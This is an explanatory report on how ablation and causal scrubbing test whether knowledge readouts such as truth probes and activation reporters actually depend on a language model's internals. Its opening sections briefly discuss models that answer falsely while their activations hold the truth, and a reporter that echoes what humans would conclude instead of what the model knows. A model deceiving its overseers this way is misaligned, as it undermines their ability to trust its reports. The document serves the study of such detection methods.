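# Ablation and causal scrubbing as tests of knowledge readouts

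## What a knowledge readout is, and three ways it can depend on a model

A knowledge readout is a function that takes the internal state of a language model and returns an answer about what the model knows. For example, a readout might take the numbers inside the network while the model processes the sentence "Paris is in France" and return "true". Researchers build readouts because a model's output doesn't always reflect the information inside it. A model can give a false answer while its internal state still separates the true answer from the false one. A readout might then serve as a lie detector, or as a way to learn things that users cannot check for themselves.

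A readout can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the model under study, here called the subject model. Ablation and causal scrubbing test for this by replacing parts of the subject model's internal state and recording any change in the answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, the last of which gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the model's *activations*.

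At each token position the layers share one running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer adds to this vector and never overwrites it. The additions come from two sorts of part: *attention heads*, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer n as a sum:

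h_n = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_n + MLP_n)

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors that the heads and the MLP of layer k contribute. Replacement tests rely on this structure, which lets an experimenter replace one term with another vector and run the later layers as usual. A *component* is anything that an experimenter can replace separately, whether one head, a whole layer's output or a single direction in activation space.

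### Probes, lenses and reporters

The simplest readout is a *linear probe*, which computes a score

s = w·h + b

from an activation vector h. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the subject model on statements with known labels, stores h at a chosen layer and token, and fits w and b so that s comes out positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The subject model itself stays fixed.

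A *lens* turns an intermediate activation into a prediction over the model's vocabulary. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that the model uses to convert its last layer's activations into token scores. Given "Paris is in", it might rank "France" first well before the last layer. Early activations may have a different format from late ones, so the tuned lens first applies a correction fitted for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens scores tokens by how strongly the current activation tends to promote them later.

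A *reporter* answers in words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) studies one such design, a language model fine-tuned to answer a question when given the question and another model's activations. The autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) are similar but need no question. One module turns an activation into a text description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match to the original.

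A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A reporter is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could answer a question about Paris without using h.

### Right answers without the model's knowledge

This worry is best known from work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even where its developers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and a reporter attached to the predictor's internal state answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture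 of the vault into an answer, whereas a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief tampers with the camera skilfully enough, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the inside of the system, and the vault example suggests how one might work. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, while the direct translator uses the predictor's representation of where the diamond is. If an experimenter could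 replace that representation without changing the predicted video, the direct translator's answer would therefore change and the human simulator's would not.

### What probe accuracy shows

High accuracy on fresh examples shows that a label is *decodable*, meaning that some function of the chosen type recovers it from the activations. Fitting a probe adjusts w and b without measuring what the subject model's later layers do with h. As Barez and colleagues point out, those layers may never use the property that the probe decodes. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the intended property.

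For "Paris is in France", one such companion is how often the two place names occur together in text. A probe that registered familiar word pairs would get this statement right, and many others. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured an effect of this kind. Its probes judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking). With the premises in the prompt, the AUC was 0.962. Without them there was no logic to check, but the AUC was still 0.817, because many false conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. When the false conclusions were made by switching roles within the sentence, which kept the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.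 So the probes also picked up some real checking of the logic, but no one could have told how much from the 0.962 alone.

The training labels can be ambiguous too. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer that the rules prescribe, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two labels are opposites. For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to play the game, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUC of 0.006 against the truth on rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 against the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had lost the information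 about the true bit. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only be recovering a copy of it, and Jayabahu does not claim that the model uses the information.

Some of the disagreement here is about what "knowing" means. Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations, so an accurate probe measures knowledge by definition. Showing what the model does with that knowledge requires separate evidence, whichever definition is used.

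### Three kinds of dependence

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 1.5 and so classifies it as true. The claim that this classification "depends on the model" could mean any of three things.

*Input dependence* means that the readout's answer changes when the activations it receives change. Every linear probe whose weights are not all zero has this property. If an activation h has a nonzero score s, subtracting (2s/|w|²)w from h, where w is the probe's weight vector, changes the score to s − 2s = −s and flips the verdict. This works even for a probe fitted to random labels, so input dependence is not evidence that a probe tracks truth.

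It matters whether the test uses the answer or the score behind it. A probe whose scores stay above zero on every real statement will call them all true, however much the scores vary. Bauer and colleagues found the same problem in reporters built on Qwen models, which often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original reporter's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, but the gap between its "Yes" and "No" scores had an AUC of 0.83.

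A reporter can be accurate without any input dependence. Asked whether Paris is in France, it could answer "yes" whatever activations it received. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a trained reporter on six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared it with the same Llama model given only the original text and the question. Both averaged 0.64. The reporter may well have used the activations, but a benchmark can't show this if the model does equally well from the text alone.

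*Pathway dependence* is a narrower property: the answer depends on information that reaches the readout through a named component or feature. Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's score is a sum as well, with one term for each component:

s = b + w·h_0 + w·Attn_1 + w·MLP_1 + …

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let b be −0.5. Suppose that one attention head, which carries facts about Paris to the last token, contributes 1.6 to the score and everything else contributes 0.4, for a total of 1.5. Now replace that head's output with its output on "Paris is in Japan", where it contributes −1.2. The score becomes −0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −1.3, and the verdict changes to false. A second probe could reach the same 1.5 with only 0.1 from this head and 1.9 from parts of the network that respond to familiar word pairs. If the swap takes the head's share from 0.1 to −0.2, the second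 probe's score falls to 1.2 and its verdict stands. Both probes have input dependence, and both might be equally accurate on ordinary statements, but only the first depends on the head to reach its verdict. (In a real network later layers also take in the head's output, so the experimenter has to rerun them after the swap. Adding up the direct terms is not enough.)

*Model use* means that the subject model's own output depends on the information the readout reads. For example, if the model must answer "True" or "False" to the statement about Paris, its answer would change if the information along w changed. The other two properties are facts about the readout, so they don't show whether the model uses the information.

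Several studies have found that probes can recover correct answers from models that answer wrongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) covers eight models and 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On every model, a linear readout recovered the answer supported by the prompt with at least 0.969 accuracy, while the accuracy of the models' own yes-or-no answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy on trials where the model had answered wrongly.

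Such gaps don't prove that the model ignores what the probe decodes, because the right information can strongly influence the model's output and still leave the answer wrong. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their questions, half of which called for "NO", while a probe reached an AUC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own output scores for the two words had an AUC of 0.887. The information was still largely present in those scores, but a constant bias towards "YES" hid it. Moving the decision threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

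Intervening on the model gives more direct evidence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by alignment with a truth probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, though it moved the probe's score far more. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so what the probe reads and what the model uses are only partly separate in this experiment.

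### The form of a test

Each of these properties needs its own experiment, but every experiment has a claim, a replacement, a predicted effect and a measured effect. The prediction has to come before the measurement and be one that could fail. In *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying how language models represent future options, Sion (2026) asks that each test specify its target, its positive controls, the rival explanations and the results that would contradict the claim. The three tests might look like this for the truth probe and the statement "Paris is in France".

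| Claim | Replacement | Predicted effect | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dependence: the verdict changes with the activations | Give the probe the activations from "Paris is in Japan" | The score falls below zero | The probe's score and verdict |
| Pathway dependence: the verdict relies on one attention head | Swap that head's output alone and rerun the later layers | The score falls below zero, and swapping other heads changes it little | The probe's score and verdict, for this head and for the others |
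| Model use: the model's answer relies on what the probe reads | Change the part of h that lies along w and rerun the later layers | The model's preference for "True" over "False" shrinks, and a change of equal size in a random direction has little effect | The subject model's output scores and answer |

Amnesic probing, which erases the information a probe has found and then checks the model's behaviour, belongs in the last row. In all three rows, the experimenter must also choose whether to replace the original values with zeros, an average, or the values from another input.

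## Choosing the replacement: zero, mean and resample ablation

The choice of replacement can determine whether ablating a head changes a probe's verdict. In the Paris example, replacing one attention head's contribution of 1.6 with −1.2, its contribution on "Paris is in Japan", changed the first truth probe's verdict to false. Setting the contribution to zero also makes the verdict false, because the constant of −0.5 and the 0.4 from everything else add up to a score of −0.1. But replacing it with 0.2, the average of the head's two contributions, gives a score of 0.1, and the verdict stays true.

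Zero, mean and resample ablation are all forms of *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activation during a run to see what changes. Experimenters often leave the replacement value implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out in a study of a vision model. They often leave the measure of damage and the reference dataset implicit too, although the outcome depends on all three.

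### Five ways to replace an activation

Let C(x) be the activation of a component on input x. Each method replaces C(x) with a different value and then runs everything after the component as usual.

- Zero ablation replaces C(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces C(x) with E[C(X)], the component's average over a dataset of inputs X.
- Resample ablation replaces C(x) with C(x′), its value on an input x′ drawn at random from the dataset, independently of x.
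- Counterfactual ablation replaces C(x) with C(x*), its value on a matched input x* that differs from x only in the relevant fact.
- Optimal ablation replaces C(x) with a*, the constant that does least damage to the output.

Optimal ablation needs a measure of damage. Let R(x) be the readout's normal output, R(x, a) its output with the component set to a, and L a loss function, which is zero when two outputs match and grows as they move apart. Then a* is the value of a that minimises

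E[L(R(X, a), R(X))].

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced this method for a model's own output, and the same definition works for a readout.

If a readout keeps its answers under zero ablation, it works when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. If it keeps them under mean ablation, it works when the component is held at its average. If it keeps them under resample ablation, it works when the component takes its usual range of values but has no link to the current input. The two comparison methods are narrower. Counterfactual ablation tests whether the answer follows one particular fact, and optimal ablation tests whether some fixed value would work as well as the component's real values.

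*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, since nothing built into a network makes zero a resting state. Setting an activation to zero therefore doesn't necessarily make it "absent". The paper uses "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with its value on a paired counterfactual input, which this report calls counterfactual ablation.

Each method also requires choices that its formula doesn't specify. A component has a separate activation at every token position, so Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position, over 20,000 samples. Their prompts had different lengths, and only the longest had a token in the final position. The mean there would have been that prompt's own activation, which identified it exactly, so they pooled the later positions. For resample ablation, they lined up prompts of unequal length by cutting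 a longer substitute short or padding a shorter one on the left. No formula gives a* for a large network, so they started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, making small adjustments that each reduce the loss.

The choice of dataset matters just as much. For a truth probe, a mean taken over only true statements represents "true", so it would push every false statement towards the wrong verdict. A neutral value requires a dataset balanced between true and false statements. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) deliberately averaged over only grammatical sentences, to see what happens when a unit takes the value typical of a grammatical sentence.

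### What each replacement does to a linear score

We can calculate how the methods differ for a linear probe by writing its score as s = c + r, where c is the component's contribution and r is everything else. We assume that the replacement does not change r, which holds if no other layer lies between the component and the place where the probe reads. Over the dataset, c has mean m and variance v.

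Zero ablation changes the score by −c. The mean squared change is therefore the average of c², which equals the variance of c, v, plus the square of its mean, m².

Mean ablation changes the score by m − c, and the average of (m − c)² is v by definition.

Resample ablation changes the score by c′ − c, where c′ is the contribution on the randomly drawn input. This change equals (c′ − m) − (c − m). Each bracket has a mean square of v, and the product of the brackets averages zero because the two inputs are independent, so the mean squared change is 2v.

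In a dataset containing only the two Paris statements, the head contributes 1.6 and −1.2, so m = 0.2 and v = 1.4² = 1.96. Zero ablation gives a mean squared change of (1.6² + 1.2²)/2 = 2.00, which is 1.96 + 0.2². Mean ablation gives 1.96. Resample ablation draws the same statement half the time, which changes nothing, and the other statement half the time, which changes the contribution by 2.8, so it gives 2.8²/2 = 3.92.

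One rule covers all three. If the replacement contributes d to the score, and d is independent of the input, the mean squared change is

v + (mean of d − m)² + variance of d.

The v term is the damage from losing the component's variation with the input, which occurs with any independent replacement. The middle term is the damage from using a replacement whose mean differs from the component's mean, and the last term is the damage from variation in the replacement itself. Zero ablation adds the middle term to v and resample ablation adds the last term, so zero ablation damages the score more than resample ablation whenever m² is greater than v.

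*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the same split: zero ablation removes both a head's reference mean and its variation around that mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study used zeros because the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The two methods should agree where m is close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that they did. In five models with average activations very near zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher across grammatical phenomena, compared with 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero.

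The factor of two under resampling has a precedent in statistics. In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) studied a standard test that measures how much a prediction depends on one input variable by shuffling that variable's values between examples. They proved that if the prediction is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, replacing one input with an independent copy raises the squared error by twice the variance of that input's contribution. Statisticians have long objected that shuffling one variable can create combinations that never occur in real data, such as a two-year-old with a driving licence, and that the model has to extrapolate to them (*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, 2019).

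Counterfactual ablation doesn't fit the rule above, because the replacement depends on the input. If c and its matched partner c* have the same mean, the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the mean squared change is 2v(1 − ρ). A component that carries only what the two statements share has ρ = 1, so the swap changes nothing. A component whose values on true and false statements are equally far from its mean, on opposite sides, has ρ = −1, so the mean squared change is 4v, twice that of resampling. The Paris head is an example. It has v = 1.96, and each swap changes the score by 2.8, which gives a squared change of 7.84, or 4v.

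*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale for a matched pair of true and false statements, where +1 is the component's own value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. For "Paris is in France" these values are 1.6, −1.2 and 0.2. Zeroing the head gives (0 − 0.2)/1.4 = −0.14, a little past neutral on the side of "false", which is why it changed the verdict when the mean did not. This position on the scale, the dose, depends on how far apart the pair's values are. If another pair had contributions of 1.0 and 0.8, the midpoint would be 0.9 and one unit only 0.1, so zero would be at −9. Zeroing a component across a dataset therefore gives each pair a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose. The mean is near neutral on average, though not for each pair, and the dose from resampling depends on which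 input is drawn.

The dose also affects the rest of the network. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which push against the neurons' signal in the normal run and push less when the signal weakens. Because of these counterweights, part of the verdict survives an ablation, and how much survives depends on the dose. The result covers only one task, read at one token, but it is a good reason not to apply the formulas above to a component deep in the network, where r also changes.

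### Three readouts with different verdicts

A change in score matters to the user of a readout only if it changes the answer. Three invented readouts show how much ablation verdicts can differ. In each, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, true and false statements are equally common, and the readout answers "true" when its score s is above zero. Without ablation, all three readouts are always right, while guessing would be right half the time.

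| Readout | Component replaced | Accuracy, zero | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = t + k − 4, where k is always 4 | k | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| s = t + 3(c² − 1), where c is +1 or −1 independently of t | c | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| s = p + q, where p = t and q = 1.5t | q | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When k is always 4, it is a constant offset that cancels the −4 and leaves s = t. Setting k to zero makes s equal to −3 for true statements and −5 for false ones, so the readout answers "false" to everything. Mean and resample ablation change nothing, because the mean and every resampled value are also 4. In the formulas, m = 4 and v = 0, so the mean squared change is 16 for zero ablation and 0 for the other two. Zero ablation correctly shows that the readout, with its current threshold, would fail without k. But k is the same for every statement, so it carries no information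 about which ones are true. Changing the constant from −4 to 0 would restore perfect accuracy without k.

**A value that never occurs.** The readout uses only the square of c, and that square is always 1. The average of c is 0, so zero and mean ablation both insert a value that c never takes, and s becomes −2 or −4. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, so the square is still 1 and no answer changes. Resampling therefore shows that c carries no information that the readout uses, while zero and mean ablation show only that the readout fails on an input it would never receive. The linear formulas don't apply because s isn't a linear function of c. The result also depends on what counts as the component. If the component were c², its average would be 1 and mean ablation would do no harm.

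Real networks have something like this. A transformer rescales its activations by their overall size before most of its steps, so later layers can respond to the size of a vector as well as its direction. The average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical vector in the set, just as the average of +1 and −1 is 0.

**Two copies of the answer.** Both p and q carry the full answer. Replacing q with zero or with its mean, which is also zero, leaves s = t and perfect accuracy. Resampling q gives s = t + 1.5t′, where t′ is the value of t for a randomly drawn statement. Half the time t′ equals t, so s is 2.5t and the answer is right; otherwise s is −0.5t and the answer is wrong. If q instead comes from a matched statement with the opposite truth value, s is always −0.5t and accuracy falls to 0%.

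So the readout can work without q, but when q is present, its verdict follows q. Zero and mean ablation test whether the readout needs q, while resampling tests whether its verdicts depend on what q carries, which is *pathway dependence* as defined earlier. Resampling p instead makes s = t′ + 1.5t, which always has the sign of t, so accuracy stays at 100%. When p and q conflict, q outweighs p, and no zero or mean ablation of a single component would have revealed this. Zeroing both at once makes s = 0, and the readout outputs "false" every time. An experimenter who had zeroed only p, then only q, might have concluded that neither mattered.

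### The case for resampling

The preference for resampling comes largely from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post in which the AI safety research group Redwood Research introduced a general method for testing claims about a network's internal workings. The method applies resampling recursively, but the post's case for resampling doesn't depend on the recursion.

Redwood Research takes the claim that a component "doesn't matter" to mean that the behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the component's activations, but not on anything about them that is specific to the current input. This is weaker than claiming that the network never uses the activations at all, which would make huge numbers a fair replacement, even though they would nearly always wreck the output. Resampling tests the weaker claim almost directly, because it keeps the component's usual spread of values and removes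 only their connection to the input. Setting a component to zero or to its mean also creates a slightly different model, which may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the claim.

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes three ways this can go wrong. One is that zeros and averages take the network outside its normal range in an unprincipled way. If a component's activations form a ring in two dimensions, their mean is in the middle, where no real activation falls. The readout with c² is the simplest case. According to the appendix, zeros are more reasonable in a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts at each training step, but researchers rarely know how such a network handles the missing parts.

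The appendix also argues that the effect on measured performance can be unpredictable. For example, a readout might estimate the year of an event and have a component that is irrelevant to the estimates. Fixing that component at its mean, a value it never takes in practice, might add 5 years to every answer. If the readout is usually 10 years too late on one set of events, the ablation raises the error to 15 and the component looks useful. If it is usually 10 years too early on another set, the error falls to 5 and removing the component looks like an improvement. Resampling uses values the component really takes, so resampling an irrelevant component would change nothing. Comparing the readout's answers with its own original answers, instead of the true years, solves part of the problem because the shift is then 5 years on both sets. However, that shift would still make the irrelevant component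 look relevant.

The remaining argument is that zeros and averages remove variation the network may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout has switched off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 triggers this backup, so M2 seems to do nothing, though the network relies on it in every normal run. Resampling M2 leaves it switched on with the wrong information, so performance drops. The appendix presents the example as somewhat unrealistic, but the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found are a milder version of it, because other parts of the network make up for some of what an ablation removes.

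A separate argument against zeros is that a probe may use a direction in activation space as an *implicit bias term* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). Suppose that activations always have a large positive value along some direction u, with very little variation. The value carries almost no information about the input, but a fitted probe may depend on it, as the first invented readout depends on k. Setting it to zero would greatly increase the probe's loss, and the experimenter might conclude that the direction held important information. Setting it to a constant closer to its usual value would hardly increase the loss.

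For this reason Belrose and colleagues ablated directions with the formula

h′ = h + P(h̄ − h),

where h̄ is the mean activation and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u. The formula moves h to its average along u and leaves every other direction as it was. (Removing the direction that the probe itself reads raises further problems, because the information may also lie elsewhere.)

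The same argument explains a weakness of the logit lens, which is equivalent to zero-ablating all later layers. If the average output of those layers is far from zero, the model may rely on it as a bias, and the lens produces distorted predictions because it leaves that average out. The tuned lens avoids this because its fitted correction includes a constant for each layer.

Implicit bias is a reason to avoid zero ablation, but not a reason to prefer resampling to the mean. Resample and mean ablation agree on the readout with k. For a linear probe that reads a component directly, leaving the normal range is also less of a concern than Redwood Research suggests, because a weighted sum behaves the same way at every value. It is a much more serious concern for a reporter, which could respond strangely to an activation that did not occur in its training, and for any component with further layers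 between it and the readout.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could have performed, at best, without the component. They call a method a *total ablation* if the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, since the matched input shares most of its words with the original. Adding random noise to the real activation is also partial.

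A replacement can do harm through *deletion*, which removes information about the input that later steps needed, and through *spoofing*, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the information in the untouched components, so that later activations stop making sense. All total ablations delete the same information, which is everything the component carried about the input, so any difference in the harm they do must come from spoofing.

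Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. It gives the right label probability 1 for both inputs. If the classifier no longer had the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label probability 0.5. The standard loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the original label, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label probability 1, and the loss is infinite. Treating this infinite loss as the value of the component's information would greatly overestimate it, since the information only distinguishes two cases.

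The same happens to the readout with p and q. Replacing q with its mean deletes its information, and p supplies the answer. Resampling q deletes the same information and, half the time, also inserts the opposite answer at a strength of 1.5.

Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing by using the least misleading constant. Li and Janson proved that no total ablation has a smaller *loss gap*, which is the increase in loss that an ablation causes. Here the loss measures the distance from the original output, so it is zero before the ablation, and the gap is the average loss afterward. The proof has three steps.

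1. For any constant a, let g(a) = E[L(R(X, a), R(X))], the average loss over the dataset when the component is fixed at a. By definition, a* is the value that makes g smallest.
2. Consider any total ablation, and call its replacement A, which may be random. Look only at the runs in which A takes a particular value a. Because A is independent of the input, the inputs in those runs are an ordinary sample of the dataset, so the average loss in them is g(a). Over all the runs, the average loss is E[g(A)].
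3. No value of g is smaller than g(a*), so an average of such values can't be smaller either. Therefore g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)].

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input. Runs that share a replacement value aren't an ordinary sample of inputs, and the information the replacement keeps about the input may help the readout. A counterfactual ablation could therefore do less damage than the optimal constant without contradicting the theorem.

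For a linear probe with squared error, the earlier formula shows that the best constant is the mean. The optimal loss gap is v, so the extra m² under zero ablation and the extra v under resampling both come from spoofing. Outside the linear case, the mean can be a poor choice. For the readout with c², +1 and −1 are both optimal constants because they leave every answer unchanged. Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 suggest that spoofing accounts for most of the damage from zero, mean and resample ablation.

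The theorem implies that if a readout fails under optimal ablation, it does at least as badly under every other total ablation with the same loss and dataset, so it needs information from the component. If it passes under resampling, it also passes under optimal ablation, because the optimal loss gap is no larger. A readout that passes under optimal ablation but fails under resampling, like the one with p and q, doesn't need the component but is affected by what the component carries.

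Li and Janson also answer the complaint about unnatural activations. The components of a network are so closely related that the value of one neuron can usually be worked out from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that never occurs naturally. This includes resampled values, which are realistic individually but not in combination with the untouched components. For Li and Janson, the problem is replacement values that act as misinformation in the later steps.

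Redwood Research argues that zeroing M2 in a network trained with dropout gives the wrong result, because it hides the fact that the network normally uses M2. Li and Janson regard zero ablation as accurate in such a network, because training has taught the later steps to treat zero as a sign that the component is providing no information. Each is right about a different question, since the network uses M2 but can manage without it.

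Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation has limits. If a component always carries strong and exact information, every constant may point to some particular input, so some spoofing remains. A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the network had not been using. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But the backup module in Redwood Research's example and p in the readout with two copies are both mechanisms of this kind. In both cases the low loss gap accurately reflects what the network could do, but it is misleading as evidence of what the network normally does.

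Spoofing can be useful evidence about a knowledge readout. If the question is whether a truth probe takes its verdict from one head, a verdict that follows misleading information from that head is evidence that it does. Spoofing is a problem when conflicting information makes the readout break down. To check for this with resampling, the experimenter can separate the draws in which the substitute statement has the same truth value as the original from those in which it differs. In the readout with p and q, all the errors fall in the second group. If a readout also made many errors in the first group, its answers would be changing for some reason other than the truth value that the head carries.

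Counterfactual ablation reduces the risk of a breakdown because the matched input agrees with the original in almost everything except the fact being tested, so Li and Janson consider it the best of the older methods where good pairs exist. The two prompts need not have opposite answers. For prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18__", a common choice changes the first year to one ending in 01. Nearly every completion is then valid, so the change removes the useful fact without asserting a false one. Such pairs take ingenuity to construct, and for many broad behaviours no one knows how to make them.

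### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question about the readout | Replacement | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would it still work, unadjusted, if the component added nothing? | Zero | A constant offset can look like information about the input |
| Would it still work if the component stayed at its average? | Mean | The average may be a value that never occurs, and a second copy of the answer can hide the fact that the readout normally uses the component |
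| Do its answers depend on the link between the component and the current input? | Resample | Conflicting information can make the readout break down, which looks the same as dependence |
| Do its answers follow one particular fact that the component carries? | Counterfactual | Anything that the matched inputs share stays in place, including other clues to the answer |
| How well could it do, at best, with no information from the component? | Optimal | The fitted constant may bring in a backup that the readout doesn't normally need |

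## How far the choice of ablation changes measured results

In the invented examples above, the verdict on a readout depended on the replacement. Researchers have measured how far this happens in real networks by repeating the same test with different replacements. A new replacement can change the size of an effect, the ranking of components, or the yes-or-no conclusion, and one of these can change without the others. If every accuracy drop halves, the ranking stays the same. If ablating two heads lowers accuracy by 10 and 9 points under one method and by 9 and 10 under another, the ranking reverses, but both heads still matter.

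The comparisons below all measure the subject model's own output. Some of their lessons apply to a probe or a reporter, and some don't.

### A conclusion that changed with the replacement

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models process rare and common words by different routes. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten filler words and the first five words again, and the model must continue with the target. They used a search program to look in each model for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between components that keeps most of the model's accuracy when all other connections are ablated. They repeated the search for four bands of word frequency and a mixture, with three samples of each, and obtained 75 circuits across the five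 models.

The circuits for different bands shared a core of connections, but each also had connections that the search selected for that band alone. If these extra connections served a function specific to their band, adding them to the core should raise accuracy more on that band than on the others. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points on the connections' own band, then the average gain on the other bands.

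| Model | Counterfactual ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the method in the first column resample ablation, but its values come from a matched prompt in which random words replace the five repeated words. It is therefore a form of counterfactual ablation as defined earlier.

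Under counterfactual ablation, the own-band advantage was only about 2 or 3 points but statistically significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation it was not significant in any model (p from 0.094 to 0.211), and under zero ablation it almost vanished. The researchers conclude that the advantage probably comes from the counterfactual replacement rather than from band-specific processing.

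The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because in the three largest models the advantage was larger under mean ablation (4.8 to 6.9 points) than under counterfactual ablation. It probably missed significance under mean ablation because the individual results varied more. In an extra analysis, the researchers added a band of very rare words, which they could not match for length. The advantage under mean ablation was then positive in every sample of every model, and the p-value fell to 0.041 in two models, though the researchers treat these p-values as exploratory.

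Zero ablation left the three largest models with less than 0.4% accuracy, so an advantage could hardly show. In the smallest model, adding the connections lowered accuracy. Only Pythia-160M kept a sizeable gain under zero ablation, and in that model the advantage disappeared.

The choice of ablation had less effect on the study's main conclusion. Under both methods, most of what these connections do is not specific to their band. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band under counterfactual ablation, and 66% to 96% under mean ablation.

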